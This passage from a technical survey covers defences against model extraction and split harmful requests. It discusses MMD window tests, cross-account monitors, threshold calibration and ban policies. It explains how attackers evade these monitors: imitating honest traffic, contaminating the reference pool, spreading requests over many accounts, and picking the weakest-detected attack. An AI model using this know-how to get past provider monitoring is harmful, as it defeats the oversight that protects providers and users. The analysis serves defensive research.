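
VarDetect used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare a client's images with the target model's training images. Liu, Guo and Dong use it to compare the sentence embeddings of a window with those of past honest queries. For a reference batch *x* and a window *y*, they calculate

MMD² = mean<sub>i≠j</sub> *K*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub>) + mean<sub>i≠j</sub> *K*(*y*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>j</sub>) − 2 · mean *K*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>j</sub>)

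where *K* is the same similarity function as in VarDetect, with bandwidth σ. The difference is that the first two terms leave out the comparison of each query with itself. As a result, the score averages zero when both batches come from the same distribution, and it can be negative.

Suppose each query's embedding is a single number representing its topic: 0 for cooking, 1 for travel, 2 for law and 3 for medicine. With σ = 1, two queries on the same topic have a similarity of 1, and queries one, two or three steps apart have similarities of 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01. The reference batch contains one query on each topic, so its mean internal similarity is 0.35. A window of four medical questions has an internal similarity of 1 and a mean similarity of 0.44 to the reference batch, so its score is 0.35 + 1 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.47. A window with one query on each topic would score −0.32. The medical window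 is unusual because all its questions are on one topic, even though each question is ordinary by itself, since the reference batch contains one like it.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Convert past honest queries to embeddings with a small public sentence encoder. Put 80% of them in a reference pool and keep the rest for measuring false positives.
2. Set σ using the median distance between honest embeddings. To depend less on this choice, average *K* over four values of σ, from half to four times the original.
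3. Draw 1,000 pairs of batches from the reference pool and calculate the score of each pair. Use the 95th percentile of these scores as the threshold.
4. When a window of 1,500 queries has arrived, compare it with 20 random batches of the same size from the reference pool, and average the 20 scores.
5. Flag the window if the average is above the threshold.

The provider needs no examples of attacks for any of these steps. The measured FPR was 0.3% per window, below the 5% of honest windows that a threshold at the 95th percentile might be expected to flag. This is probably because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while each window's score is an average of 20 and so varies less. When Liu, Guo and Dong used only one comparison per window, the FPR was 5.3%. Five comparisons worked about as well as 20.

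### Results at different attack shares

The tests covered 14 combinations of attack and honest traffic and used four extraction methods. Liu, Guo and Dong also adapted six other detectors to use the same embeddings and set their thresholds from honest traffic alone. PRADA detects unnatural spacing between queries, and SEAT counts pairs of similar queries. The energy score is based on a query's distance from clusters of honest queries, while CAP measures how broadly the queries cover the embedding space. The table gives the share of windows that each detector flagged.

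| Detector | Honest windows | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 86.0% | 95.4% |
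| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

MMD had by far the fewest false positives. It also had or tied for the highest TPR at every attack share except 5%, where Mahalanobis distance had a higher TPR. Because the other detectors ran at higher FPRs, the table understates MMD's advantage at a low FPR.

The Mahalanobis detector's FPR also varied widely between runs. On the medical questions, it flagged every honest window in one of three runs and none in the other two, which follows from the mean and spread of its FPR. Some of its false positives may come from an unlucky choice of reference data. A provider could notice this problem by testing the detector on recent honest traffic.

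PRADA and SEAT did much worse on text when Liu, Guo and Dong kept the detectors' original rules, and neither could distinguish attackers from honest clients. PRADA raised an alarm on 51.6% of honest clients' query streams and 49.0% of attackers'. SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest accounts and 15.0% of attackers'.

SEAT's original rule treats only a high number of similar pairs as suspicious. Extraction queries taken from an encyclopedia may be more varied than a customer's film reviews and so contain fewer similar pairs. The adapted versions flag unusually high or low scores. This change raised SEAT's TPR, averaged over the five attack shares, from 34% to 78%, but also raised its FPR from 7% to 13%.

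### Why small attack shares need long windows

The MMD score falls quickly as honest queries dilute an attack. *K* is equivalent to multiplying matching entries of two much longer vectors and adding the products, and the MMD is the distance between the average long vectors of the two batches. If 5% of a window consists of extraction queries, its average moves 5% of the way from the honest average to the attack average. The expected score is therefore

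MMD² ≈ *s*² · *D*

where *s* is the attack's share of the window and *D* is the score of a window that contains only extraction queries. At a share of 10% the score is 1% of *D*, and at 5% it is only 0.25%.

To detect such a small score, the provider has to reduce the chance variation between honest windows, which is roughly proportional to 1/*n* for windows of *n* queries. Windows of 1,500 queries vary about one-fifteenth as much as windows of 100. If the attack's share of the queries halves, the provider needs a window about four times as long to detect it.

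On five of the 14 combinations, Liu, Guo and Dong found that when 5% of the queries in a window were part of an attack, MMD detected 1.2% of windows with 100 queries and 74.4% of windows with 1,500. When 10% of the queries were part of an attack, those rates were 4.8% and 93.6%. When at least half were, MMD detected close to 100% of windows at every window size tested.

Most accounts may send too few queries to fill a long window. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so the average account would not have filled one window of 1,500 queries. A provider could use shorter windows for each account, which should work if an account sends only extraction queries. If the provider instead tests all customers' traffic together, an attacker on a service that receives 10 million queries a day would have to send 500,000 a day to make up even 5% of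 the traffic.

### The effect of the honest traffic

The results also vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. One group of attacks copied classifiers built on the language model BERT. The attackers' queries were either random words or Wikipedia text, and Liu, Guo and Dong tested both against the same normal traffic. The table gives MMD's TPR for windows in which 5% or 10% of the queries came from an attacker.

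| Honest traffic | Random words, 5% / 10% | Wikipedia text, 5% / 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 88% / 100% | 53% / 100% |
| Pairs of sentences to compare (MNLI) | 65% / 100% | 11% / 100% |
| Reading-comprehension questions (SQuAD) | 86% / 100% | 4% / 61% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 91% / 100% | 4% / 51% |

Wikipedia text was harder to detect than random words in every case. It was hardest to detect among the SQuAD and BoolQ questions, which are about Wikipedia articles. It was easier to detect among film reviews because their style and subject are very different.

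The choice of sentence encoder mattered less. Across five encoders, the TPR at an attack share of 5% ranged from 52% to 72%, and the FPR stayed below 2% per window.

The FPR may be higher than 0.3% in a real service. In each test, the honest windows came from the same dataset as the reference pool, and most of these datasets contain a single type of text. Real traffic changes from week to week. If a large customer started using the model to summarize contracts, a window with many of that customer's queries could exceed the threshold even though nobody was attacking. Liu, Guo and Dong acknowledge that normal traffic can drift, and recommend regularly recalculating the threshold from recent honest queries.

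### Attackers who imitate normal traffic

An attacker who expects an MMD test can choose queries that look more like honest traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong simulated this with MeaeQ, an attack that copies a classifier by querying it with selected Wikipedia text. The target model labelled film reviews as positive or negative. One variant of the attack penalized queries that raised the MMD score, and another chose the queries closest to honest ones.

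| Attack | TPR at a 5% share | TPR at 10% or more | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement with the target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| With an MMD penalty | 70% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Closest to honest queries | 78% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

Both variants made the attack only slightly harder to detect, and they reduced the copy's accuracy by about nine percentage points. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on a task with two labels, so the copy lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

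The test covers one attack on one small task, and the attacker could only choose among existing texts. Liu, Guo and Dong note that an attacker might do better by paraphrasing useful queries in the style of honest ones. A language model could do this easily, so imitation may not always reduce accuracy as much as it did in this test.

### Attack queries in the reference pool

The method assumes that the reference pool contains only honest queries. A provider that builds the pool from old traffic may include an unnoticed attack. To measure the effect, Liu, Guo and Dong added extraction queries to the pool and recalculated the threshold. The table shows the share of windows flagged.

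| Attack queries in the pool | Honest windows | Windows with 5% attack queries | Windows with 10% attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When the pool contained 5% attack queries, the detector flagged most honest windows and almost no windows with a 5% attack share. This follows from the earlier formula. If *r* is the attack's share of the reference pool, the expected score becomes (*s* − *r*)² · *D*, so the two shares affect the score only through their difference. In the table, the four cells with a difference of five percentage points have rates between 57% and 63%, and the two with a difference of ten points have rates of 90% and 94%.

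An attacker could therefore hide by sending extraction queries at a steady rate while the provider is collecting its reference data. The detector would then treat the attack as normal and traffic without it as suspicious. It still caught every window that contained only attack queries (a TPR of 100%) at every level of contamination.

A sudden rise in alarms on trusted traffic would be a sign that the pool is contaminated. Liu, Guo and Dong suggest starting from a trusted set of queries and controlling what enters the pool later. This conflicts somewhat with their advice to keep the pool up to date, because the provider has had the least time to check recent traffic.

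### The October 2026 benchmark

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested MMD, PRADA and SEAT on two attacks that acquire their queries differently. Each attack sent 1,000 queries:

- SeqKD (sequence-level knowledge distillation) takes queries from a fixed pool. Real user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, make up 80% of the pool. The rest are questions from public datasets on subjects such as mathematics, science and general knowledge.
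- QEDKS (query-efficient domain knowledge stealing) generates queries on a chosen subject. It expanded three starting questions into 498 queries using templates, then asked 499 follow-up questions about the answers.

The detectors classified batches of 50 queries, and every query in an attack batch came from the attacker. Liu, Zhao and colleagues set the thresholds using 16 batches of normal traffic and measured the false-positive rate on four others.

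| Attack | Detector | Attack batches flagged | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | MMD | 0% (0 of 20) | 0% (0 of 4) |
| SeqKD | PRADA | 5% (1 of 20) | 25% (1 of 4) |
| SeqKD | SEAT | 5% (1 of 20) | 0% (0 of 4) |
| QEDKS | MMD | 100% (20 of 20) | 0% (0 of 4) |
| QEDKS | PRADA | 0% (0 of 20) | 25% (1 of 4) |
| QEDKS | SEAT | 100% (20 of 20) | 0% (0 of 4) |

MMD and SEAT detected all of the QEDKS traffic and almost none of the SeqKD traffic, while PRADA failed on both. The differences in TPR are far too large to be due to chance, but four normal batches are too few to measure an FPR. PRADA's 25% FPR comes from a single false alarm, and a detector with a true FPR of 50% would have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the four batches.

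QEDKS queries are easy to recognize because they share templates and concentrate on one subject. In the June study, MMD also detected every window in which at least 10% of the queries came from a medical version of this attack. SeqKD's queries, by contrast, are mostly prompts that real people wrote for their own purposes, which the attacker resends to collect the answers.

MMD compares the distributions of two sets of queries, regardless of what the client will do with the answers, so it can miss an attacker who sends ordinary prompts and flag an honest customer who sends unusual ones. Liu, Zhao and colleagues likewise conclude that the detectors respond to differences in query distribution. The detectors in the previous section had the same weakness with natural images.

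SeqKD avoided detection without clearly producing a worse copy. In the benchmark's experiments with Llama models, the SeqKD copy answered 61.1% of test questions correctly and the QEDKS copy 59.1%. With Qwen models, the SeqKD copy scored 57.6% and the QEDKS copy 63.3%. An attacker who wants to copy a model's general abilities may therefore have little need for unusual queries, but one who wants expert knowledge of a single subject has to ask many questions about it.

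MMD might still detect SeqKD in practice, because the benchmark used much shorter windows than the June study, and a longer window can reveal a smaller difference. The two studies also differed in their query sources, encoders and honest traffic, any of which could have contributed to the different results. Window size can't be the whole explanation, since MMD caught every QEDKS batch with only 50 queries.

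A longer window might reveal the 20% of SeqKD's queries that come from public datasets. If honest traffic contained only chat prompts, these queries would act like an attack share of 20%. If they also differed from honest traffic as much as the extraction queries in the June study did, windows of 1,500 queries should be more than enough to detect them, since MMD detected 94% of such windows when the attack share was 10%. Neither study tested SeqKD with windows of that size. Liu, Zhao and colleagues also don't name the source of their honest queries, so it is hard to judge how similar they were to SeqKD's. An attacker could in any case leave out the dataset questions and send only real user prompts.

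### Harmful requests split over several queries

Comparing queries across accounts can also reveal attempts to obtain forbidden output in parts. Suppose an attacker who wants help breaking into a computer system uses one account to ask how to list the files on a server, another to ask for a summary of a log file, and a third to ask how to decode a string of text. Each request could come from an honest engineer, so a probe or classifier that examines one exchange at a time is unlikely to flag any of them.

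Comparing whole distributions is poorly suited to this problem because an attack may involve only a few queries among thousands. Detectors instead search earlier traffic for requests related to the new one. They have to link requests that serve the same goal even when their wording and immediate subject differ.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) introduces a monitor that groups similar conversations from different accounts. A language model first scores how suspicious each request is. The monitor then converts the conversation to an embedding and assigns it to the nearest clusters of earlier conversations. If the request is fairly suspicious, or its clusters have collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse the request. Most requests never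 reach this last stage, so for about 99% of requests the delay is close to that of an ordinary monitor.

The monitor was tested on cybersecurity tasks that an automated attacker had split across conversations, and on honest conversations with coding and web-browsing assistants. The table compares it with a monitor that uses the same language model but is given only one conversation at a time. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest conversations with at least one refusal.

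| Honest conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | FPR per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts with one another raised the share of campaigns caught by about ten percentage points at similar false-positive rates. Detectors still catch split requests much less reliably than the best ones catch extraction. With 272 attack conversations and 27,200 honest ones, a false-positive rate of 1.47% means refusing a request in about 400 honest conversations. Real traffic probably contains far more than 100 honest conversations per attack conversation, which would make the related requests harder to find.

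At a looser setting, the new monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns at a false-positive rate of 4.30%, while the ordinary monitor needed a rate of 9.01% to catch as many. Brown and colleagues also measured how many steps an attacker completed before detection, because a refusal near the end of a campaign prevents little harm. In their comparison at 100 to one, attackers completed at most 25 harmful steps in 99% of campaigns with the new monitor, and at most 37 with the ordinary one.

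*TwinGate*, by Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), uses two encoders to compare each request with all earlier ones, without any information about accounts. If the first, an ordinary text encoder, finds a near-duplicate among the earlier requests, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision, which prevents common harmless questions from setting off new alarms. The second encoder is trained to place parts of the same harmful request close together, even if they concern different subjects. TwinGate blocks a new request if this encoder finds a sufficiently close match.

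On harmful goals that were not in the training data, TwinGate blocked at least one request for more than 76% of goals, with a false-positive rate below 0.2% per request. Among the attacks it caught, the first block came on average at request 2.65, so the attacker had already received one or two answers. When Sun and colleagues required two matches before a block, TwinGate caught 73% of the goals and the first block came on average at request 3.40. With three matches, it caught 51% and the first block came at request 4.11.

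These figures may not carry over to other attackers. The test goals were new, but the same three language models split the requests in both the training and test data. A person or a different model might divide a task in ways the encoder has not learned to connect. The FPR also isn't comparable with that of the monitor by Brown and colleagues, because a conversation can contain many requests and each could trigger a false alarm.

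An earlier study, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), also found that monitoring many separate inputs together reduced misuse, but that attackers could still often avoid detection by splitting up their requests.

Any such detector has to decide which requests to group together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that the provider may miss an attack if it treats one attacker's requests as coming from several unrelated people, and may mistakenly detect an attack if it combines requests from unrelated customers. When honest customers' requests also arrive from new accounts with no history, the provider can't tell them from an attacker's requests for the same information, so blocking more attacks means blocking more honest customers.

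## Setting the threshold and deciding whom to block

A provider usually has plenty of honest traffic and few examples of attacks, so it can set a detector's threshold from benign scores alone. This keeps the false-positive rate (FPR) low for a single query or traffic window. The provider could still ban many honest customers, because false positives accumulate over an account's queries and attacks are rare.

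### Calibrating on benign traffic

Suppose a higher score is more suspicious and the provider wants an FPR of 0.1% per query. It can calibrate the detector in four steps:

1. Score 10,000 queries that it trusts to be honest, and sort the scores.
2. Set the threshold at the 11th-highest score, so that ten scores (0.1%) lie above it. This is the 99.9th percentile, a type of quantile.
3. Score a separate set of honest queries and count how many exceed the threshold.
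4. Repeat the process as traffic changes.

The third step, checking the threshold on a second sample, is necessary because the threshold depends partly on chance features of the first. The check is also imprecise. If the true false-positive rate (FPR) is 0.1%, a second sample of 10,000 queries will usually produce between 4 and 17 false alarms, a measured rate of 0.04% to 0.17%. A provider that tests only 100 honest windows and gets no false alarms can't rule out a true FPR of 3% per window.

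The choice of quantile also affects how many attacks the detector misses. Liu, Guo and Dong evaluated their MMD test on windows in which 5% of the queries came from an attacker. Lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised the true-positive rate from 74.4% to 83.6%, and the false-positive rate from zero to 1.6% per window.

An overall FPR can be low even when the FPR for one group of customers is high. If 1% of honest queries are about computer security, and the detector flags 10% of those and no other honest queries, the overall FPR is 0.1%, but every false alarm affects security specialists. A provider should therefore measure the FPR separately for each large group of customers.

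Drift can raise the FPR without any change to the detector. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is at the 99.9th percentile. If new customers or a new product raise the average score by half a standard deviation, the FPR rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%. Regular recalibration corrects this, as long as the new reference data contain no unnoticed attacks.

### Conformal p-values

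A conformal p-value measures how unusual a query's score is compared with *n* benign calibration scores:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the query's) / (*n* + 1)

If there are 999 calibration scores and four are at least as high as the query's, *p* is 5/1,000 = 0.005. The provider flags the query if *p* is at most a chosen level α. Deep k-Nearest Neighbours calculates its credibility value in nearly the same way as *p*.

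This rule flags an honest query with a probability of at most α, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The guarantee requires the honest query and the calibration queries to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. With 999 calibration scores, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 0.5% chance of being among the top five. Since *p* can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1) with *n* calibration scores, a provider needs at least 999 of them to use an α of 0.1%.

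The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the true FPR can be well above α if the provider's set is small. With 999 scores and an α of 0.1%, the provider flags any query that scores above all of them. The true FPR then has a 37% chance of exceeding 0.1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%. With 99,999 scores, the true FPR would nearly always be between 0.08% and 0.12%.

Exchangeability fails if traffic has drifted since calibration, or if the provider scores calibration windows and new windows differently. Liu, Guo and Dong also compute a p-value for each window, but they compare an average of 20 MMD scores with single scores. To use the guarantee, a provider would have to score calibration windows exactly as it scores new ones.

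### How false alarms add up over an account

If each honest query is flagged independently with probability α, a customer who sends *n* queries is flagged at least once with probability 1 − (1 − α)<sup>*n*</sup>. For α = 0.1% and *n* = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%. The provider can reduce wrongful bans by requiring several flags before banning a customer. The table shows the probability that an honest customer reaches each limit on flags.

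| Flags required | Customer with 1,000 queries | Customer with 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 8% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 97% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 54% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 0.3% |

A limit of five flags works well for the smaller customer but would get nearly every customer of the larger size banned. The limit therefore has to rise with the number of queries.

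Waiting for five flags before blocking a user adds little delay when the detector catches most attack queries. The fifth flag comes after about six attack queries on average if the detector flags 90% of them, but after about 250 if it flags only 2%. Waiting for five flags cannot stop a jailbreak that needs only one prompt.

These calculations fail when queries are correlated. Suppose a customer has ten documents and sends 100 slightly different versions of each, and the detector makes the same decision about every version of a document. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.999<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1%, much lower than 63%. But one mistaken decision flags all 100 versions of a document, so the chance of reaching five flags is also 1%, compared with 0.4% for independent queries. Raising the threshold to as many as 100 flags doesn't reduce this customer's chance of being blocked.

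One remedy is to count a group of similar queries as one flag, but a detector that looks for near-duplicates would then lose its evidence of an attack. The provider can instead calibrate on whole accounts by replaying the past queries of many honest customers, counting each customer's flags, and setting the limit at a quantile of those counts. This preserves the correlations between each customer's queries, but the provider needs at least 999 honest accounts to guarantee an FPR of 0.1% per account.

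The provider could also set a stricter threshold for each query. If each benign query has a probability α of being flagged, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* benign queries is at most *n*α, even if the queries are correlated. To keep that chance to at most 1% for a customer with 1,000 queries, the provider could set α to 0.001%. This would require at least 99,999 calibration scores, and the detector would miss more attacks.

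### When attacks are rare

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are:

share of real alarms = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where π is the share of windows that contain an attack. Liu, Guo and Dong's detector had an FPR of 0.3% per window and a TPR of 93.7% when 10% of a window's queries came from an attacker. Suppose one window in 1,000 contains such an attack. Among 100,000 windows, 100 are hostile and the detector flags about 94 of them. It also flags about 300 of the 99,900 honest windows. Only 94 of the 394 alarms are real, or about 24%.

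| Hostile windows | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 76% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |

Catching more attacks would hardly increase the share of alarms that are real. If one window in 1,000 is hostile, that share would be only 25% even with a TPR of 100%. Lowering the FPR to 0.1% while keeping the current TPR would raise the share to 48%. If real traffic is more varied than the test data and the FPR is 1%, the share falls to 9%.

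Whether 24% is good enough depends on what the service does after an alarm. A service that receives 10 million queries a day fills about 6,700 windows of 1,500 queries, so this detector would raise about 26 alarms a day. A small team could investigate them, but automatic bans would be much harder to justify, since three-quarters of them would be mistakes.

### What to do about a flagged query

The actions differ in how much they harm an honest client and in how much they reveal about the detector.

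| Action | Cost to an honest client | What an attacker may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the query | One lost answer | Which query the detector flagged |
| Ban the account at once | Loss of the service | That the latest query probably crossed the threshold |
| Ban after a random delay | Loss of the service, slightly later | Only roughly when the detector raised the alarm |
| Return altered answers | Wrong or less useful answers, possibly without warning | Little, until the attacker notices the change |
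| Pass to a stronger classifier or a person | A delay, and some loss of privacy if a person reads the query | Little, unless the second check leads to a refusal |

Li, Shan and colleagues chose to have Blacklight reject flagged queries because this does little harm to honest users and works even if an attacker has many accounts. They note that rejection is effective only if the detector flags most of the attack's queries. Suppose an attack needs 1,000 answers and the attacker can replace any rejected query with another. The attacker has to send about 2,000 queries if the provider rejects half of them, and about 50,000 if it rejects 98%.

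A ban also stops queries that the detector would have missed, but only until the attacker opens another account. It reveals some information about the detector, which Chen and colleagues measure in bits, where *b* bits can distinguish 2<sup>*b*</sup> possibilities. If an account can send up to 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) queries and a ban can follow any of them, the ban's timing could reveal up to 20 bits.

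To reduce how much a ban reveals, Chen and colleagues suggest banning accounts only at certain query totals. If the provider waits until an account's total reaches the next power of two, there are 21 possible moments for a ban, so its timing reveals at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. But an attacker may then send up to twice as many queries before each ban, and so need only half as many accounts. The provider could instead space the possible totals 10% apart. A ban would then reveal at most 6.7 bits, and the number of accounts lost in their most effective attack would fall only from 97 to about 88.

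Any delay in blocking lets the attacker collect more answers. This matters little if the attacker still needs thousands of queries to make an adversarial example, but each extra answer helps someone who is copying the model. If the query is a jailbreak, the provider has to stop the reply immediately, even if it bans the account later.

A provider can make an attack fail without an obvious refusal by altering its answers. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) describes a defence that returns inconsistent labels for queries unlike the training data. Honest customers with unusual images would get those labels too, and may rely on them. A wrong label for a medical scan could do more harm than a refusal. Li, Shan and colleagues add that misleading an attacker convincingly takes extra computation and record-keeping, and that the provider must avoid accidentally giving correct answers.

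A provider can also withhold valuable information from everyone, which requires no detector. OpenAI shows users summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) describes an internal test in which OpenAI trained two copies of a smaller model, one on the full reasoning and the other on what users see. The copy trained on the full reasoning usually did better after initial training. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computation tested, and did worse with less. Summaries therefore seem to give limited protection against copying, and honest users lose the full reasoning.

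When few alarms are real, the most useful response is to check them a second time. Suppose a stronger classifier examines the 394 flagged windows from the earlier example. If it confirms 90% of the attacks and 5% of the false alarms, about 84 attacks and 15 false alarms remain, so 85% of the confirmed alarms are real. The improvement will be smaller if both detectors make the same mistakes, such as flagging any customer whose queries are about an unusual subject.

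A provider could reject a query after one flag, since a mistaken rejection does the customer little harm, but consider a ban only if the account's whole record would be very unlikely for an honest customer.

### One query store per account or one for all

A provider that keeps a separate store for each account can't tell when a banned attacker returns with a new account. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) note this limit in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, which studies attackers who repurpose a model for a different task.

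Stateful Detection can't flag an account's first 50 queries, so an attacker could avoid bans altogether by dividing the Boundary Attack's average of 14,720 queries among 295 accounts. An attacker who used one account at a time would lose 288 to bans. Because the two strategies require nearly the same number of accounts, the protection comes mainly from the price of an account.

A shared query history removes this advantage. Rashid and Such keep one history for all users of a malware classifier. When it is full, they drop the oldest queries instead of clearing it, so an attacker can't erase earlier queries by triggering an alarm. Their complete system, which also combines several kinds of evidence, made query-based attacks at least 80% less successful at disguising Android and Windows malware.

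Sharing the store across accounts also creates more accidental matches. Suppose two unrelated honest queries have a one-in-a-million chance of looking like near-duplicates. A new query then has a 0.1% chance of matching at least one query in an account's store of 1,000, but a 63% chance in a shared store of a million. The provider therefore has to calibrate the threshold with a store of realistic size.

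Queries may also match because thousands of people send the same news photograph or ask the same exam question. If the target model always gives the same answer to the same input, an attacker learns nothing new from an exact copy, so the provider could ignore exact copies. This wouldn't help with a popular photograph that customers have cropped or compressed in different ways.

Storage is a smaller problem than it may seem, because the total depends on how many queries the provider keeps, not how it divides them. Chen and colleagues calculated that a customer using Google's image service at its maximum rate would send 10.8 million queries in 100 hours. The embeddings of those queries would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost $0.14 a month to store at the prices of the time. Searching a shared store is harder, but Blacklight's table lookup makes it practical.

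Chen and colleagues point out that keeping customers' queries longer than necessary also creates a privacy risk. Blacklight stores salted one-way hashes instead of images, and the provider can replace the salt whenever it empties the store. But if customers share a store and the provider rejects one customer's confidential-looking document as a near-duplicate, that customer can infer that someone else recently sent almost the same document.

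As a compromise between these two designs, a provider can combine the stores of accounts that appear to be connected, for example through a payment card or an IP address. This produces fewer chance matches than one store for all customers. But people in the same university or office may share an IP address, so a shared address is weak evidence that they are working together.

### What AI companies disclose

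The campaigns that AI companies reported in 2026 used so many accounts that each account sent fairly few requests. The table compares the OpenAI and Anthropic figures in the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* with those for the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February.

| Reported activity | Accounts | Requests | Average per account |
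|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three campaigns reported in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Anthropic, ten days of one proxy network, reported in September | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
| OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | About 4 |

OpenAI's figure counts only requests that matched one extraction pattern, so the accounts may have sent other requests. Still, four requests are too few for a test that needs 50 stored queries or a window of 1,500. A provider has to recognize the pattern in single requests or analyze many accounts together.

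The companies describe their signals only in general terms. In February, Anthropic said it had built classifiers, tools for finding coordinated accounts, and systems that recognize behavioural patterns, but it gave no error rates. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, named two signs in an interview relayed by Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*: accounts that send thousands of requests instead of a few dozen, and many new accounts appearing at the same time. A successful new business customer could also send thousands of requests, and students in a university course could all open accounts at the same time.

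AI companies say more about what they do after detection. OpenAI found related prompts across more than 15,000 users and banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. It also tightened its sign-up controls. OKdiario reports that by November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) adds that OpenAI bans whole networks of accounts together. This prevents an attacker from moving to the next account in the network, but an honest customer wrongly linked to a network could lose their account. Anthropic has strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters exploited most often, so honest applicants face extra checks too.

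Outsiders can't verify the claims about who was responsible or how well the defences work. OpenAI attributed the core of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI's post also gives no success rate for the extraction attempts.

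In October, Anthropic reported that "early evidence" suggested new methods had reduced the data that distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. This estimate can include only extraction that Anthropic detects, so it would miss an attacker who had learned to avoid detection. The company also claimed a false-positive rate of less than 0.1%, but The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* does not specify whether the rate is per account or per query. If it is per account, up to 1,000 in every million honest customers could be wrongly flagged. If it is per query, most honest customers who send 1,000 queries could trigger at least one false alarm.

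OpenAI has published more specific numbers for a different kind of defence. OKdiario reports that automated attacks recovered the hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and its original safeguards, and 0.2% with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. These results come from OpenAI's own test and measure how well the model protects its reasoning, not how accurately the company identifies accounts to ban.

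Attackers may also be able to replace banned accounts more easily than Chen and colleagues assumed. They expected each account to require something like a valid credit card. According to Adevărul, stolen card details and compromised AI accounts are available on the dark web, and Klein said that some organizations create tens or even hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts. He considered the problem very hard to stop completely but worth slowing down.

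Some ways of copying a model leave the provider no account to ban. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations between legitimate customers and AI models. Those customers sent their queries for their own purposes, so even a perfect detector of adversarial queries would not flag them.

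## Limits on detection when the attacker knows the detector

A detector's true-positive rate applies only to the attacks its designers tested, and an attacker who knows the detector can look for others. Detection rates have often fallen sharply when researchers let the attacker adapt this way. Two theoretical results explain part of the difficulty. One links detecting adversarial examples to classifying them correctly, and the other links a stateful detector's detection rate to its false positives.

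### Why fixed attacks are a weak test

Suppose a provider tests a detector on five attacks and catches 99%, 99%, 98%, 97% and 60% of their queries. The average is 91%, but an attacker who knows the results will choose the last attack and get 40% of their queries through. The attacker can also design a sixth attack, for which the provider has not measured a detection rate. In the earlier toy classifier, the altered dog photograph stood out because its first and third activations were too high for a cat. Someone who knew this would look for an alteration that also keeps those two numbers low.

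Attackers can also try many variations of an attack. If a detector has a 99% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, an attacker who tries 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. Whether this is practical depends on the consequences of each failed attempt.

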